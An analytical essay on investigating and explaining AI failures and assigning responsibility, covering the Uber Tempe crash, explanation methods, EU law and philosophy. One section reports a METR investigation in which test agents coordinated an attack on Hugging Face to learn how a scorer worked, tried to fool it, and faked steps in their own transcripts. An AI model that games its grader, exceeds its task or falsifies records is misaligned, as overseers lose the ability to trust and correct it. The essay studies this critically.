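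2. She replays the case by feeding the recordings into the same software. If the software brakes at the same moment and with the same score, her copy is good enough to experiment on. If she skips this step, her later results may be true of the copy but not of the car.
3. She varies one thing at a time, such as the sheet's motion or the threshold. Otherwise she knows what came before the braking but not what it depended on.
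4. She looks for similar cases in the records of other cars. Without them, she can't tell a freak event from a habit.
5. She states a cause, how certain she is of it, and what she couldn't check. If she leaves out the last two, readers may take a guess for a finding.

The recordings used in the replay come from a car that braked. If the engineer raises the threshold to 0.95 and the software drives on instead, the recordings no longer match where the car would be, and she needs a simulator from that point on.

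Agents built on language models are harder to replay, because most of them choose their words partly at random. The engineer has to rerun the case many times and count how often the agent repeats its original action. If it never does so in 100 reruns, she can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 3%. An agent that handles 1,000 such cases a day might still repeat the action up to about 30 times a day.

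The first step depends on whether the system kept any records. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible technology, proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that investigators would need this to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to hold anyone accountable. (They use "black box" in the aviation sense, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in this debate.)

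The proposal is easiest to carry out when a robot's internal state consists of readable items such as "obstacle ahead". For a deep neural network, the recorder could store millions of activations that nobody knows how to read. It might not need to store them, since an engineer with the inputs and the exact weights can usually recompute them. The recorder keeps evidence from being lost, but it doesn't make such a network easier to interpret.

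### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software classified the woman.

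| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
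| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds.

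The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to hold back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no good reason, as in the braking example. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s², so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

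The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this design mattered. They imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when it recognised the emergency. At 7 m/s², it would have needed 26.6 m to stop. But the local police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which shortens the distance to 20.7 m. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would still have hit her, but at about 19 mph. A tool that varied only the inputs couldn't have found this, because the system's delay and braking limit were design choices.

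The NTSB drew on several records. Uber supplied the data and a playback, and the investigators confirmed the car's movements using Volvo's own recorders. The operator told them that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the system. The tablet's records showed no such activity, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds.

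Two simulations covered the third step. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, against 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the crash with software from six months later, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Both results are plausible, but each company was testing its own product. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had already changed how its software handled both people away from crosswalks and objects whose classification changed, so one successful rerun can't show which change would have saved the woman. Uber would have had to test the changes one at a time to find out.

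The comparison with earlier cases was less informative, because they gave little warning of this accident. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars over about 18 months. In 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In its findings, it described the software's errors as a limitation that Uber had failed to manage. Even with a very detailed account of what the software did, the investigators still had to judge which of several causes to put first, and the NTSB states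 that it does not assign blame.

### What an end-to-end network would have left

The investigators could write their timeline because Uber had built the system in separate stages. One stage detected and classified objects, another predicted their paths, and another planned the car's movements. Each stage passed on its results in terms engineers had chosen, such as "bicycle" or "static", and the system logged those results. The log entries are better evidence than most post-hoc explanations because the next stage used them. The investigators could therefore follow the error from one stage to the next without LIME, SHAP or a heatmap.

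The logs are less helpful for explaining what happened within a stage. They show the classification switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object", but not what in the sensor data made it switch. To explain that, someone would have had to examine the classifier itself.

An end-to-end network is a single trained model that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. After the same crash, investigators might have had the images, the commands and the weights, but no entry reading "bicycle, staying still". They could still replay the crash and vary it by removing the bicycle, moving the woman to a crosswalk or making her walk faster, and they might discover that the network brakes late for people with bicycles in unexpected places. But they would find no hand-written rule that discarded her history. The network might have acquired a similar weakness in training, and to locate it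 they would need tools for reading its internal activity.

A manufacturer could make the network also list the objects it detects. The list would resemble Uber's logs, but unless the steering and braking depend on it, it may not show what determined them. The same applies to the reasons XYZ-Drive gives alongside its commands.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Software agents can leave fuller records than a car, because many of them write out their reasoning as they work. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two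 of its employees worked on the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each transcript were only one million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

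METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' exercises, rather than by stealing the answers. Each exercise required the agent to use one particular flaw in a piece of software, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved that way. The agents had already worked out how to produce the code that proved success. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained without using the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

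According to METR, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set it up to do that, so they could have passed by simply submitting the code. An investigator who had only a record of their actions would have struggled to see why they went to so much trouble, but their written reasoning revealed the mistaken belief that explained it.

METR was right to write "seemed." The investigators used AI classifiers to examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. They identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR says that the two motives are often hard to separate and that it did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

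The evidence also consists largely of what the agents wrote, and a chain of thought can leave out a real influence. However, some of what they wrote was unflattering. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their behaviour also fits METR's account, since many had spent the two days before the attack on other projects to deceive the scorer or find out how it worked. The claim that most of them cared about the scorer is therefore well supported, but there is weaker support for the claim that it mattered more to them than solutions.

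One test of this would have been to tell fresh copies of the agents that the scorer wouldn't read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and METR could not query it. The audit therefore lacked the replay and variation steps for that model.

The agents had tried to falsify their transcripts to deceive the scorer, and at least 96 transcripts contain faked steps, in which the recorded command or its result is not the real one. All the fakes investigators found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. Parts of many transcripts were also missing.

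To check how complete their collection was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They traced 99 of the messages to agents in their collection. Before their third visit, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, OpenAI ran a similar check and found that the collection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. An investigator who accepts the first records a company offers can easily miss most of what happened.

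Since nobody could read everything, the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers also ran on. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no case of deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have noticed one. Using one opaque system to explain another makes a huge audit feasible, but someone then has to check the second system as well.

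OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed the questions it would cover, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that all important removals were marked. It also discloses that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a full investigation should include that question and could take weeks or months. The NTSB, which has a legal mandate to investigate, published its Tempe report 20 months after the crash.

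### Explanations chosen by an interested party

After an accident, the manufacturer usually has the system, data and staff needed to explain what happened, and a reason to prefer some explanations to others. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, where everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, where the provider benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest. An engineer debugging her own system is an example of the first, and a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue is an example of the second.

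They argue that the provider doesn't have to lie, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. It can choose the method and its settings, the model itself, and the reference data (the cases the decision is compared with). Most of their examples use standard datasets.

- Four attribution methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.
- On data about German borrowers, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
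- Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
- In an invented example with two groups of people, changing the reference data moved nearly all the credit from one input to the other.

The braking example works in the same way. A manufacturer that would rather discuss the wind than its software's ability to recognise people can compare the plastic with a motionless object of the same shape in the same position. That object scores 0.40, so motion accounts for the whole rise to 0.90. The rear driver's lawyer can instead compare the plastic with a moving object in the same position that looks nothing like a person. That object scores 0.30, so shape accounts for the whole rise. Both calculations are correct, but a judge who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

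Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should test the system directly. Even to check whether an explanation matches the system, she must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. They argue that once she can do that, she no longer needs the provider's explanations. She can choose her own cases and look for the behaviour that worries her, which the provider has no incentive to point out.

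Bordt and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the manufacturer's explanations useless once an examiner can test the system herself. She can vary the braking software's three inputs in an afternoon, but a camera image has millions of pixels. A heatmap from the manufacturer could help her decide where to start, provided she then runs her own tests. She might also use SHAP herself. Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble explanation methods, but say the important thing is that she designs and runs them.

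This kind of access would have strengthened both investigations. In Tempe, the NTSB could have altered the software involved in the crash one feature at a time instead of relying on Uber's single rerun. In the Hugging Face case, METR could have tested its account of the agents' motive. An independent examiner still has to choose what to vary and what to compare, but the party with the most to lose no longer makes those choices.

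### What the law requires after the event

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the logs may no longer exist if someone complains after that. The Act gives the logs' purposes, including identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. A company could therefore comply without recording the kind of intermediate results that were so useful to investigators in Tempe.

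These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Bordt and colleagues found no clear duty to explain in an earlier draft of the Act.

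The starting date of this right is less clear. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the European Commission proposed to postpone, which suggests that it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in that chapter, so people may find the right hard to use before December 2027.

These provisions have little effect on either the car or the missile in this debate, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves the requirements for cars mainly to vehicle approval laws.

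The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

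The court suggested that the company might satisfy this duty by explaining how far the result would have changed with different personal data. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of those for each borrower. A lender could therefore meet the duty by choosing a true explanation that leaves out whatever it would rather not discuss.

The judgment also offers some protection against this. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority can then compare what the company tells the customer with what the company does. This is still less than Bordt and colleagues want for an examiner, because receiving information does not let the examiner run the system.

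For cars, the law focuses mainly on recorders. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering, requires a recorder for automated driving. It logs when the system was switched on or off, when the system prompted the driver to take over, when an emergency manoeuvre began and ended, and when the car detected a collision. Each event is timestamped to the second, and the relevant software version must be identifiable. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require broadly similar data.

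An event data recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. The EU requires one in new cars. In the United States, the federal standard applies only if the manufacturer chooses to fit one. That standard has long required five seconds of data from before the crash, and a 2024 rule extends this to 20 seconds for future vehicles.

These recorders can show whether the person or the software was driving, which courts need to know before they can decide much else. In the braking example, they would show that the car braked hard under automated control just before the collision. They wouldn't have to record the score of 0.90, the threshold of 0.8, or whether the software had classified the plastic as a person. In Tempe, the software changed its classification of the woman several times in little more than a second, and a recorder that met only these minimum requirements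 would have stored none of those classifications.

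## Which kinds of responsibility an explanation supports

If the audit of the braking goes well, the rear driver learns which inputs the braking depended on and that someone at the manufacturer chose the threshold. He may still not know whether anyone did anything wrong. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap think that in some accidents nobody did, and that a better audit would not change this.

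### The gap and its neighbours

Matthias, who named the gap, starts with an ordinary machine and its manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, its operator is responsible for the result. If it does something the manual doesn't cover, such as failing to stop when she brakes, she has an excuse, because she didn't have enough control over it. But a learning machine's behaviour changes with experience, so nobody can write a manual that covers everything it will do.

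Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should be held responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejected all three. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, gives the usual reasons. The designers could not have predicted the weapon's choice, the officer did not pick the target, and a machine without consciousness cannot appropriately be blamed or punished. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be answerable for unjust killings in war.

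People easily confuse a responsibility gap with the difficulty of finding the culprit. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of stepping in chewing gum on the street. Somebody dropped it and deserves a reprimand, but you will never find out who. They also discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Several people were responsible, but so many had contributed that it was hard to say how much responsibility each had. In both cases, we lack knowledge about who is responsible or to what degree. In a true responsibility gap, there is no culprit, so even a perfect record of events would not reveal one.

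Oimann also separates easy cases from hard ones. If a programmer deliberately makes a weapon target civilians, she is responsible, and the weapon is her tool. A case is hard when the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. An investigator usually can't tell at the start which kind she has, and an explanation can help her find out. In the Tempe crash, the audit uncovered decisions that people had made and could be asked to defend, such as delaying braking for one second.

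### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the one in culpability. People are culpable when they deserve blame for a wrong and have no excuse. AI creates new excuses, because a crash may be avoidable even though no individual could have predicted or prevented it. If people can regularly escape blame this way, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

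An explanation of the braking can test the engineer's claim that nobody could have expected it. If the software treats any upright moving object as person-like, a short track test with a carrier bag would have revealed the problem, and her claim looks weak. If the software reacted to a rare reflection of the sun, her claim looks much stronger. But the explanation describes the software on the day of the collision, while her excuse depends on what she knew, or should have known, when she approved the design. To judge that, the investigator needs her test records and a standard for how much testing a careful engineer does. Hindsight can also bias the judgment, because the braking will seem more predictable to someone who has just read why it happened.

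A gap in moral accountability appears when people can no longer answer each other's questions about why they did something. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain her diagnosis to a patient because she relied on an opaque system. A heatmap would let her point to the part of the scan that influenced the system. She would still have to say why she trusted the system, and the clinic would have to give her time for the conversation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include a lack of occasions and incentives for such conversations among the causes of this gap.

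Public accountability requires officials to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, which can question them, judge them and impose consequences. When a welfare office automates its decisions, much of the discretion moves from the case officer to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks, who described contractors in some US states that could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems they had built.

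Suppose an autonomous system refuses a claim, and an explanation shows that it had recorded the claimant's income as too high. She can now correct the figure, but she can't tell from the explanation who wrote the rule, which official has to defend it, or whether the same error affected thousands of other people. A contractor can also explain every refusal while keeping the system itself secret.

The remaining gap concerns active responsibility. One example is a manager at a technology company who believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their harmful effects is not her job. Another is a group of soldiers who know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or can't resist pressure from their superiors. An explanation of one bad decision might alarm the manager or teach the soldiers something about the weapon, but it can't make the manager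 accept the duty or protect the soldiers from that pressure.

### Why explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary

These examples show why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think explainable systems are not enough to close the gaps. Some of the causes lie in organisations, contracts and professional habits, which a tool for analysing a model does not change.

They also argue that explainability is sometimes unnecessary. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for the manager of a car company, or the head of a road safety agency, who allows a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They are to blame because they knew about the opacity and went ahead. (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it more controversial to apply this to developers, who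 have less power over such decisions.)

Lauwaert and Oimann reach a similar conclusion from the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He cannot control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he got in, so he is responsible. They think a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car are in the same position. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both should know what kinds of accident may happen.

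This argument goes too far if knowing about a risk is enough for blame. Every driver knows that she might hit a cyclist, yet people don't blame a careful driver for an accident she couldn't avoid. They blame the driver with epilepsy because the risk he took was unreasonable. The argument therefore works for a commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a crowded city, but less well for the owner of a car that has passed demanding tests and is safer than a human driver.

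In that case there may be nobody to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Oimann describes, compare such accidents to the collapse of a bridge in a storm so rare that its builders reasonably decided not to design for it. They think people should accept some such accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object that it is still unclear what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers should not decide this alone. Explanations can inform this discussion by showing what kinds of mistakes remain, but they don't determine how many of those mistakes the public should tolerate.

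### Causes and blame

Oimann rejects the idea that opening the black box can close the responsibility gap. She argues that this idea confuses moral responsibility with causation. Technical tools can at best identify who or what caused the harm, whereas the gap concerns whether anyone may fairly be held responsible for it.

She uses ordinary hierarchies to show that causal and moral responsibility can differ. When a superior gives an order and leaves the details to a subordinate, the causal link between the order and the outcome weakens, but moral responsibility still passes up the chain of command. The braking example shows that, conversely, something can be a cause without being morally responsible. A complete list of causes would include the wind, the lorry that lost the sheet, the engineer who chose the threshold and the rear driver's distance from the car in front. It makes no sense to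 blame the wind, but the list doesn't show which causes can fittingly be blamed.

A defender of explanation tools can reply that fair blame requires knowledge as well as causation. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces this condition to Aristotle, who held that people can be ignorant of what they are doing, whom they are affecting, or what instrument they are using. Someone who relies on an opaque system doesn't know her instrument well enough. Lauwaert and Oimann, in their chapter, also make knowledge a condition of responsibility and accept that a responsibility gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. If explanations make more consequences foreseeable, they affect who can fairly be blamed.

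Whether this reply succeeds depends on when the person gets the explanation. Suppose a car brakes for a sheet of plastic in March and a collision follows. In April, an audit finds that the software will brake for any large sheet moving in the car's lane. In June, another car running the same software brakes for another sheet, and another collision follows. The same explanation is correct for both collisions, but the manufacturer already had it before the second, so its engineers can no longer claim they couldn't have foreseen the accident.

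For the March collision, the explanation can only serve as evidence of what the engineers should have known, for instance by showing that an ordinary test would have exposed the fault. It can't change what they knew at the time. Oimann is therefore right that tracing the causes of an accident doesn't make anyone culpable for it. But if she means that explanations have no bearing on the gap, she underrates them, because an explanation of one accident can remove ignorance as an excuse for the next.

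*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* describes a similar connection. If someone undertakes to ensure that an algorithm doesn't discriminate against women, and a later audit finds that it favours men, it becomes appropriate to blame her because she had accepted a duty and the audit shows that she didn't fulfil it.

### Getting the reasons before the decision

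Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith apply the knowledge condition to a person in the loop. They argue that she can often be responsible for acting on a system's advice only if she has access to the system's reasons when she decides.

Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses software to recommend job applicants. The software recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. It has been accredited, so Herbert has good grounds to trust it, and he follows its advice. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. They compare him to a woman who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. She is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution.

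An explanation could change Herbert's position even if the software never used race directly. If it showed that the software had relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and that most people in the neighbourhood are Black. He could then compare how the software had rated similar applicants.

In a second version of the case, Herbert disagrees with the software. He has read the applications himself and thinks April is one of the best three candidates because she has good grades, relevant experience and a foreign language, but the software leaves her out of its top three. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which without knowing its reasons, so either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that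 unexplained advice is of no use to him when he agrees with it and leaves him unable to make a well-founded choice when he disagrees.

If Herbert knows the software's reasons, he can check whether he disputes the facts it used or the significance it gave them. Baum and colleagues show that a counterfactual explanation may not be enough for this. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the software reports that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The bribe might have cancelled the value of her degree, counted as evidence of dishonesty, or both. Herbert needs to know which before he can decide whether he agrees.

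The argument from disagreement is weaker than the argument from bias. If Herbert knew that the software had been right in 70 of the last 100 disagreements, he could sensibly follow it without knowing its reasons. (Such a record would be hard to compile in hiring, because a company rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, but in medicine a later biopsy can show who was right.) But Herbert couldn't learn from a good record that he was discriminating in April's case, so the argument from bias still holds.

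That argument depends on the explanation being faithful. If the software used April's postcode but the explanation cited her lack of management experience, Herbert would discriminate against her, and the recorded reason would look legitimate. He would also have a better excuse than if he had received no explanation, because he had looked for a problem and found none.

If the explanation is faithful and Herbert has time to use it, he can discover the bias before he rejects April and so prevent a wrong, which is active responsibility. The same explanation makes it fair to blame him afterwards if he ignores it. However, Baum and colleagues accept that when there is no time for an explained handover, as with some self-driving cars, it may be better to automate fully and leave a responsibility gap open.

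### Answering the people affected

Coeckelbergh bases his case for explainability partly on knowledge and partly on the people a decision affects, whom he calls responsibility patients. He argues that responsibility involves them too, and that they can demand reasons from whoever made or used the system. A judge who lengthens a prison sentence on a program's advice owes the prisoner an explanation, and an airline owes one to the families of passengers who die when its automated controls fail.

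On this view, the duty to explain belongs to people, and technical tools are useful to the extent that they help people fulfil it. A manufacturer doesn't fulfil it by only sending the rear driver a table of Shapley values. Someone has to work out what he wants to know, probably why the car brakes so hard with traffic behind it, and give him reasons he can understand and challenge. Coeckelbergh doesn't require complete transparency for this, since people never give each other complete causal histories either.

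He worries that the speed and volume of systems such as automated missile defences and high-frequency trading may make it impossible to answer, because "the 'Why?' always comes too late". This is true if the purpose of asking is to stop the decision, but it is not true of answering in general. The bereaved families in his own example can only ask after the crash. A late answer may be all they can get, but it still matters to them, even if it turns out that nobody was to blame.

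Baum and colleagues think an answer alone may not be enough. If Herbert's company discriminated against April, she should be able to hear the reasons and also hold someone to account, with an apology and perhaps a sanction. An explanation can help her demand this, but it can't ensure that anyone deserves the blame.

### How explanations can shift blame

Explanations may also lead people to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* argues that an algorithm that appears to give reasons will seem more like an agent, and so attract blame that should go to its developers. In studies the paper reviews, participants already blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

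The paper also warns that explanations can shift blame onto the people a decision affects. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with more collateral, the outcome seems to have been under her control, even if she had no way to get more. The bank can then treat the refusal as something she could have avoided, which draws attention away from the people who chose the lending rule. Developers who want to escape responsibility can exploit this by choosing explanations that emphasise the algorithm or the applicant.

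The evidence for this is indirect. The studies show that people blame machines, that reasons affect how people assign blame, and that people often trust explanations too much. The paper combines these findings into a prediction but reports no experiment in which adding an explanation moved blame from developers to anyone else. The prediction is plausible, and it is a reason to test explanations on the people who will receive them.

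The paper discusses the users of algorithms only briefly, suggesting that they could compensate victims out of their profits and could shift responsibility onto the people affected in some of the same ways as developers. But users may also absorb responsibility from designers because they are close to the harmful decision. The knowledge condition increases this risk. Suppose that a car mistakes a pedestrian for plastic, displays "Plastic sheet ahead" and drives on. The manufacturer could argue that the passenger had been told what the car was doing and should have braked. But she had less than a second in which braking could still have stopped the car in time, about long enough to read the message but not to act on it.

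The same problem can arise with slower decisions. Most participants in Spillner's experiment missed an instruction hidden in an explanation, although nobody was hurrying them. If a company shows its staff an explanation of every recommendation but does not give them the time, training and authority to disagree, the explanations mainly allow the company to blame them later on the grounds that they had the reasons.

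### Does "after the event" mean "only passive"?

According to the rejoinder, an explanation that comes after a split-second action can serve only passive responsibility. This inference depends on premise B5, that such an explanation can't help people foresee or prevent harm. B5 is true of harm that has already happened, but active responsibility concerns future harm, and the same software may be about to make the same mistake in another car.

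In the example with two collisions, the April audit comes too late to prevent the March accident but two months before the June one. If the engineers use it to correct the software in May, they fulfill their active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class accountability as a passive form of responsibility but also credit it with preventive effects. Officials who have to reflect on their failures can do better next time, and people who expect to be questioned pay more attention to how their actions affect others. The NTSB goes further by investigating crashes to prevent more of them, without assigning blame.

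An explanation serves active responsibility when someone with a duty to prevent harm uses it for that purpose, whether before the first accident or after one. A critic could object that an explanation given after an accident is passive, and that only the later correction is active. But this would apply equally to an explanation given beforehand. Herbert's explanation prevents nothing until he decides not to reject April.

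Learning from an audit succeeds only if the explanation identifies something that will recur and someone has the power to change the software. A list of credits for one sheet of plastic may be a poor guide to what the car will do about a cardboard box. The manager who thinks that preventing harm is not her job could read the whole audit, pay the rear driver and leave the threshold where it is. The explanation would then serve only passive responsibility, because of her conduct rather than the explanation's timing.

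Speed still matters, but on a scale of weeks instead of milliseconds. Suppose 10,000 cars run the same software and each meets a loose sheet of plastic once a year, which makes about 27 encounters a day across the fleet. If the manufacturer corrects the fault two weeks after the first collision, the cars will meet about 380 more sheets before the correction. If it takes 20 months, as long as the NTSB took to publish its Tempe report, they will meet nearly 17,000.

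The inference is sound for harms that no similar case will follow. If an automated defence system starts a war by mistake, an excellent explanation may help historians more than it helps anyone prevent a repetition. The inference is also sound for the first victim, who gains nothing from a correction made after her accident. B6 should therefore be narrowed considerably, from the claim that a late explanation serves only passive responsibility to the claim that it can't help people prevent the harm it explains.

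The narrower claim still supports a serious criticism of manufacturers. Each lesson learned from a collision involves harm, usually to someone who didn't agree to take part. If an engineer could have found the fault in a simulator but waited for an accident to reveal it, she has failed in her duty to the driver in that accident, even though correcting the software afterwards fulfils her duty to the next driver.

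## What can be explained and settled before deployment

A human driver may also brake hard for a sheet of plastic. If the police ask her why, she will probably have an answer, perhaps that she mistook it for a child. Most people would assume that this answer reports what made her brake. If it doesn't, nobody can say for certain why she braked either, and critics need another reason to object to machines in particular.

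### What people know about their own quick decisions

Kovite (2019), a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, argues in *I, Black Box* that soldiers are much less explainable than their commanders suppose. One of her examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He later gave sensible reasons: five missiles were too few for a real attack, the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite thinks probably influenced his decision more than the reasons did. She may be right, but one man's recollections aren't enough to establish it.

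An experiment can test whether people mention what influenced their answers, because the experimenter controls the influence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to make a particular answer more likely later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when the students had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the share of these answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

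In another of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment from 1931 in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, the experimenter casually set one cord swinging. They typically thought, within 45 seconds, of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third then mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited that one. Language models that follow a hint without mentioning it behave much the same way.

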